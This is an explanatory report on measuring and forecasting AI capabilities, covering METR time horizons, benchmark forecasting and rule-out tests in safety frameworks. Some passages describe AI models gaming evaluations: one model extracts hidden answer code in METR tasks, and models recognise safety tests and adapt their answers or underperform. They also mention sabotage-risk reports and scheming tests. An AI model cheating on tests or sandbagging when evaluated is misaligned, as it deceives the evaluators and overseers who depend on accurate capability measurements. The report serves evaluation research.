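The first three models rank in the same order on the puzzles as on both mathematics tests. The puzzle-trained model scored 52.9% on the puzzles, which by that pattern should put it above 72.6% on AIME, but it scored 19.6%. Including it lowers the correlation between puzzle and AIME scores from 0.97 to 0.42. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the reversal between the last two is large, with the puzzle-trained model 20 points ahead on the puzzles and 53 points behind on AIME.

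Testing on puzzles that were not used in training did not prevent the problem. The smaller version of the experiment had a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles scored 44.4% on an easier set of puzzles, compared with 9.0% for the Instruct version of the same size, but it scored 4.6 points lower than the Instruct version on MATH 500.

Faults in a checker can widen the gap further. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the checkers for two of Enigmata's puzzle types accepted only one stored solution, even when others were valid. A model that trains on such puzzles can raise its score by learning which solution the generator tends to store, but this would not help it on other tasks.

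Testing on tasks from a different generator may not make the proxy reliable again either. The games-trained model had never trained on Reasoning Gym, but its score there rose by more than seven points. It did not get measurably better at fixing bugs. An evaluator using Reasoning Gym as a proxy would have predicted an improvement that the agent benchmarks didn't show.

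## How well can success on long research tasks be forecast?

METR tests agents on tasks of many lengths, from some that take a person a few seconds to others that take many hours, rather than replacing long tasks with cheaper proxies. It uses the results to calculate each agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. Forecasters extrapolate the growth of this time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to carry out long research projects by itself.

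### A curve that links success to human time

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. Each agent then attempts every task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. Measured in doublings of task length, the curve is

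P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 2025 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.7. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success.

This is an item response model with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The difficulties come from people's working times, not from the AI results as they would in a Rasch model. A longer task is therefore harder for every agent by assumption, so a fitted horizon can't be evidence that AI abilities form an order.

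Each agent has its own slope β, whereas in the two-parameter model each item has its own. As a result, tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent, but the ranking of agents can change with the success rate required. An agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.5 has an 80% chance of success on 18-minute tasks. An agent with a horizon of 90 minutes and a β of 1 has the same chance on 34-minute tasks, so it ranks higher at 80% despite its shorter horizon.

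Long procedures mostly don't count as long tasks under METR's definition. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn. At five seconds per number, this would take a person about three hours, but several people could each add up a part, so success would not show a three-hour time horizon.

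### Does human time put tasks in the right order?

Over a wide range, the time a task takes people predicts how likely AI models are to complete it. In METR's original data, the leading models completed nearly all tasks that take people less than four minutes and under 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

The order is much less clear among tasks of more similar length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted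 held-out results better than METR's.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, too. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. If difficulty depended only on how long a task takes people, GPT-5 would have had roughly a 50% chance on each of these tasks, and with six attempts per task, it would have passed every attempt or failed every attempt on only about 3% of them. Unless the tasks it always passed happened to be the shorter ones, there must be pairs in which it reliably fails the shorter task and passes the longer one. Slips can't explain these pairs, which are order violations when tasks are ranked by human time.

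The subject of a task may explain some of this. Claude Opus 4.5 had low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours, even though success on longer tasks raised its time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the low accuracy is because Anthropic may avoid training its models on cybersecurity.

### Measured horizons up to November 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. The table gives some of the resulting estimates, along with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quoted in March, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake:

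| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 720 | 318 to 3,960 |

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them, so even the order of the longest tasks depended largely on estimates. In May, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

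Cheating also adds uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on November 20, 2026. The title of the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), refers to abilities useful for AI research and development. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can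 complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that horizons will keep doubling at the same rate. The answer depends on which years one uses to estimate that rate. Here are three forecasts for a year after Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, using the doubling times METR published in January:

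| Models used | Doubling time | Forecast horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the middle forecast was very close. However, nothing in the data available in January was a reason to prefer it to the other forecasts, and METR has changed its tasks since then.

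Cotra's forecasts had a similar problem. In mid-January 2026, she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance it would be below about 40 hours. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. November's figure of about 40 hours was at the top of her first range and well below her second guess.

A trend forecast can succeed even if skills have no order. Suppose that each year's best model solves ten more of 100 tasks than the last, but chance determines which ones. Its total would be perfectly predictable, but knowing which tasks it had solved wouldn't help predict whether it could solve any of the others. The steady growth in METR's horizons doesn't depend on the order of tasks either. *How to game the METR plot* reproduces this growth from overall accuracy on HCAST, one of the three task sets METR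 combined.

Errors in the human times also affect a trend less than they affect a single model's horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% after accounting for people who had failed the tasks, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks.

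### Forecasting through a general score

Another approach is to estimate a model's general ability and then convert it into a score on a particular benchmark. In *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto summarised models' scores on standard benchmarks with up to three principal components and used these to predict other results, including scores on agent tasks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance in the benchmark scores.

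Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. Four of the methods go through a measure of general ability in this way, and the other two predict benchmark scores directly from release date or computing power. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and forecast the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. They first compared how well four facts about a model predict its scores:

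| What the forecaster knows about the model | Root mean square error (points) |
|---|---|
| First principal component of its other benchmark scores | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Forecasts based on a model's other scores had less than half the error of forecasts based only on its release date. A trend can therefore predict the frontier well even if it predicts a particular model's performance poorly.

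To forecast frontier models' scores, Pimpale and colleagues extended the rise in general ability over time along a straight line, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ability into a benchmark score. The error for the best models was 8.2 points when they measured ability by the first principal component, 9.5 when they used Elo, and 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. All of these tests used single-turn benchmarks, and some covered only two months, so they don't establish that the method works for agents or over a year.

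Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless applied the Elo version to three agent benchmarks. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, with a score of 1 for expert performance. These were their projections for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

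When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high. That is fairly good for a forecast made almost a year ahead, when the best published score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%. The forecast may have been too high partly because its curve levelled off at 100%, whereas OpenAI's later audit implied that a model without inside knowledge might be unable to exceed 83.6%.

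A model's score also depends heavily on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, 29 points below its best published score. Its Elo rating is the same with either scaffold, so a forecast based only on general ability could not have predicted the difference.

The uncertainty was far greater for research work. RE-Bench results were available for only eight models. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that agents would match experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is wide enough to fit almost any outcome.

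Even a good forecast of a benchmark's average score may be of little use for predicting results on its individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Owen could predict average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

### Tests of research judgment

Research also requires choosing worthwhile questions and judging whether an answer is any good, and neither has a simple right answer. METR has begun to test these abilities. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of conceptual reasoning about arguments (METR, 2026).

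The November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

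Models can do much better when they can learn from experiments. To test only how well models choose and interpret experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) has the same coding agent run the experiments for every model. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences between models can't come from how reliably they write code. A correlation between TasteVal and a procedural test would therefore be better evidence that rule-following is linked to research judgment than a correlation between RE-Bench and a procedural test, because in RE-Bench an agent has to do everything itself.

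Some commentators doubt that general scores are a good guide to how well models do research inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

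These comparisons mix different kinds of tasks, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Forecasters could divide by the ratio if it stayed constant, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the inferred one from June to October. A correction based on the June figures would therefore have been too small by October.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

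Most agent benchmarks score code by running tests on it. To find out what those tests miss, METR's *Research Update* evaluated an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, one per task, and found that all of them needed more work before the projects could accept them.

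Only four of the 15 solutions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough estimates by people who didn't write the original code.

Four solutions are a very small sample. Even if 60% of solutions that pass the tests were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 2.6% of the time. The news item *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, which is a less extreme result. The two projects METR chose also have unusually high standards, and a better scaffold or more specific instructions might have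 helped the agent.

A gap like this makes score forecasts too optimistic, but it doesn't necessarily change how models rank. If half of every model's passing solutions were acceptable, the order would stay the same. METR's review gives some reason to doubt that the share is the same for every model, because faults in documentation, formatting and testing were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. If that holds in larger samples, passing the tests is weak evidence of quality in the rest of the work. Developers who train models to pass tests could then raise scores without making the code much more usable.

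### Describing tasks by more than their length

Vague goals cause a similar problem. Benchmarks contain few tasks with vague goals because these are hard to score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of clearly specified two-hour tasks and 20% of vague ones. It will score 56% on a benchmark in which 90% of the tasks are clear, but it will succeed only 40% of the time in a job where half the tasks are vague, even though the tasks are the same length.

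Some researchers therefore propose recording several features of each task, not just how long it takes a person. These could include the cost of the labour, the time from start to finish, what somebody would pay for the result, and how much information a person working with an AI has to give it. Analysts could then check which features predict success and look for a missing feature where predictions fail. Not every plausible feature will be useful. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid had little to do with how hard the job was for AI.

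One possible new headline measure is the combined cost of human and AI labour. Human times are becoming hard to collect because few people want to spend days on a programming task without AI tools. A cost measure would let people use those tools and would give an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so evaluators would have to keep separate sets of tasks for different dates.

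Using several features would make it harder to tell whether a benchmark resembles real work. Most people have some idea of how long real projects take, but nobody has a comparable sense of how they are spread across eight features at once. A forecast with more features also has more ways to fit past results by accident. Ge and colleagues' predictor used 15 features and still did worse on new coding benchmarks than on familiar ones.

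## When does failing a simple task show that a model cannot do a complex one?

Even if evaluators can't forecast how well a model would do on a dangerous task, they may be able to show that it can't do the task at all. Suppose that breaking into a well-defended computer system requires finding flaws in software. If a model can't find the flaws in a few small practice programs, it presumably can't break into the system either. The argument has two premises:

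- The dangerous task requires a certain skill.
- The model failed a test of that skill because it lacks the skill.

The first premise is that the dangerous task requires the skill being tested. If both premises are true, the model can't do the dangerous task. Evaluators call a test used this way a *rule-out test*. Passing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the task may require other skills too.

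### Rule-out tests in safety frameworks

Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

One of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. To rule it out, Anthropic built a set of tasks that includes scaled-down versions of its researchers' own projects. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reasons that a model that can't do most of these tasks would fall short of an entry-level researcher, so a low score is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. It makes the same argument about cybersecurity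 challenges in which the model has to exploit insecure software on a remote server, since a model without this skill is unlikely to carry out attacks by itself or help experts much.

Google's lighter tests for updated models rely on similar reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026).

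Rule-out tests can also be part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI called them an aspiration for its own training runs. An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the claim that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

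*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, assuming that a model that can't manage these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In one scenario, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system, serve as proxies for this scenario. Results below the apprentice's level are meant to show that the scenario is of no concern.

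Goemans and colleagues require evidence for both premises. Evaluators must show that the challenges resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success at those steps, and that the tests brought out everything the model can do. Their template treats each claim as either true or false, but they suggest attaching probabilities in future versions.

### How much a failure lowers the probability

Suppose that, before any testing, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can do a complex task. Models that can do it fail the proxy test 5% of the time, and models that can't do it fail 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect these results:

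| | Fail proxy | Pass proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the complex task | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Cannot do it | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 490 models that fail the simple task can do the complex one, so failing lowers the chance that a model can do the complex task from 20% to 2%. Passing raises it only to 37% (190 of 510), because many models that can't do the complex task also pass the simple one.

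A model that can't do the complex task is 12 times as likely to fail the simple one as a model that can (60% compared with 5%). A failure therefore divides the odds that the model can do the complex task by 12, from 1:4 to 1:48, which is a chance of about 2%. If the next generation of models starts at even odds, the same failure leaves a chance of 8%. If evaluators clear ten models for release, each with an independent 2% chance of being able to do the complex task, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one of them can.

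The 5% is the least well-supported number in this calculation. To measure how often capable models fail the proxy, evaluators would need models they already know can do the dangerous task, but a warning test is most useful before any such model exists. Apollo Research, for example, could check its early tests for scheming only after it had results from the later ones.

### Succeeding without the skill

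The first premise is false if a model can reach the same goal another way. An agent that makes mistakes when sorting 500 numbers can call a sorting function, and one that can't produce a fact from memory can look it up. The agent then doesn't need the original skill, but it must identify when a tool would help, operate it correctly and use the result. A better test for ruling out success on a complex task would therefore give the model every tool it could have during the real task.

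Suppose that a quarter of the models that can do the complex task lack the tested skill and rely on a tool instead. If the proxy test doesn't allow that tool, these models will fail it 60% of the time, as often as models that can't do the task. The failure rate among all capable models then rises from 5% to about 19%, and a model that fails the proxy test has a 7% chance of being able to do the task. Milestone estimates also miss agents that succeed by another route.

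People can also supply what a model lacks. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had poor taste in finding simple solutions and couldn't manage week-long tasks by itself. That is good evidence against full automation, because a model must be able to do every part of a researcher's job to replace the researcher. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that AI could greatly speed up AI progress without full automation. People could still choose the research direction while models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, and progress might become fast enough to create the same risks as full automation.

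A demanding threshold is easier to rule out, since a model that fails at any essential part of the job does not meet it. But ruling it out provides less reassurance, because a model might be able to cause the harm by doing only most of the job.

### Failing despite having the skill

The second premise depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. One of Anthropic's tests asks for a faster version of a piece of low-level code. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300 times, so changing the scaffold moved the result from just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week. If Anthropic had set a rule-out limit of 300 times and used only the standard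 scaffold, it would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Weak prompting can have a similar effect. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a faulty scaffold causes failures in 30% of the tests regardless of what the model can do. Models that can do the complex task will then fail the simple one 34% of the time, and models that can't will fail it 72% of the time. Failure is now only about twice as likely for a model that can't do the complex task, so a failure lowers the chance that the model can do it from 20% to 10%.

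A model may also underperform when it recognises a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### When a model passes the rule-out tests

A test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on its set of scaled-down research projects would rule out its AI R&D-4 threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604. Opus 4.6 also passed the limits on most of a second set of research tasks. On one of these, it made a program that trains a small language model run 34 times as fast, when four times was enough to pass. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests for this threshold no longer provided useful evidence, and said it would probably stop using them.

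*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks are *saturated*, meaning they no longer separate models well. Older benchmarks are saturated more often.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed one of Anthropic's autonomy tests for a lower level, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and needed more than 22.5. Anthropic didn't argue that this failure also ruled out the higher level, as it would if AI abilities came in a strict order. That argument would have been weak, because the model missed the threshold by little more than one problem, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that many of its difficult problems had faulty tests.

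Instead of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model, so none of the 16 believed it had crossed the threshold.

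METR considered the survey weak evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the risk could be substantial even with 16 such answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The survey was also introduced to staff as a main input to the decision on the threshold, which may have encouraged them to understate the model's abilities. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

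Anthropic also looked at real work inside the company and found many research tasks that the model had failed to complete but that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. This evidence is more direct than a proxy score because the tasks are part of the job.

The company has since relied less on showing that its models can't do something. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold required more subjective judgments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work and on the safeguards against this. Two weeks later, a new version of its policy introduced regular reports on the risks from all its released models. Such reports can take safeguards into account, so they don't have to depend entirely on a model failing a test.

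### Making a failure more convincing

In the worked example, a model that fails one proxy has a 2% chance of being able to do the complex task. If it also fails a second, independent proxy that has the same error rates and tests the same skill, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But two tests that use the same scaffold aren't independent. If half of the capable models that fail the first test also fail the second, the chance falls only to 1.7%.

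An evaluator who uses many proxies can also pick a convenient failure. If an evaluator runs ten tests and clears any model that fails at least one, a capable model with an independent 5% chance of failing each has a 40% chance of being cleared. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which a model does badly, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

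Another remedy is a safety margin. Suppose models that can do the complex task average 70 on a proxy and the others average 45, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If evaluators clear models that score below 60, a cleared model has a 4% chance of being able to do the complex task, again assuming a 20% chance before the test. Lowering the limit to 50 reduces that chance to 0.8%, but it also raises the share of incapable models that the test fails to clear from 7% to 31%.

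A margin can also allow for progress between rounds of tests, but evaluators have to know how large to make it. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer for growth in scale. The company later said that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

Stronger elicitation addresses the second premise. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the model tools, improving its prompts and scaffold until further work brings little gain, and fine-tuning it on examples of the task. Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score among them. In its cybersecurity tests, it counts a challenge as solved if one of 30 attempts succeeds.

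Thirty failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a challenge. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually fail all 30, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 500. The number of attempts a test needs therefore depends on how many an attacker could make and whether failed attempts would expose the attacker.

End-to-end trials depend less on the first premise because they test something close to the whole task. In one biology trial, experts with doctoral-level training used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a complete laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus. Their procedures averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8, and the result was also well above its previous limit of 4.5. The trial covered only the written plan, so it didn't test whether the participants could have noticed and corrected their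 errors in a laboratory. The time allowed may also have mattered, because a group that used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 critical errors but had four days instead of three.

A successful trial can show that a model has a capability when proxy tasks leave the question open. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts who tested Astra found it could discover unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system and build working attacks on them. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had classified the model as Critical after further evaluations. If the experts had found nothing, OpenAI would still have had to consider whether more time or better tools would have changed the result.
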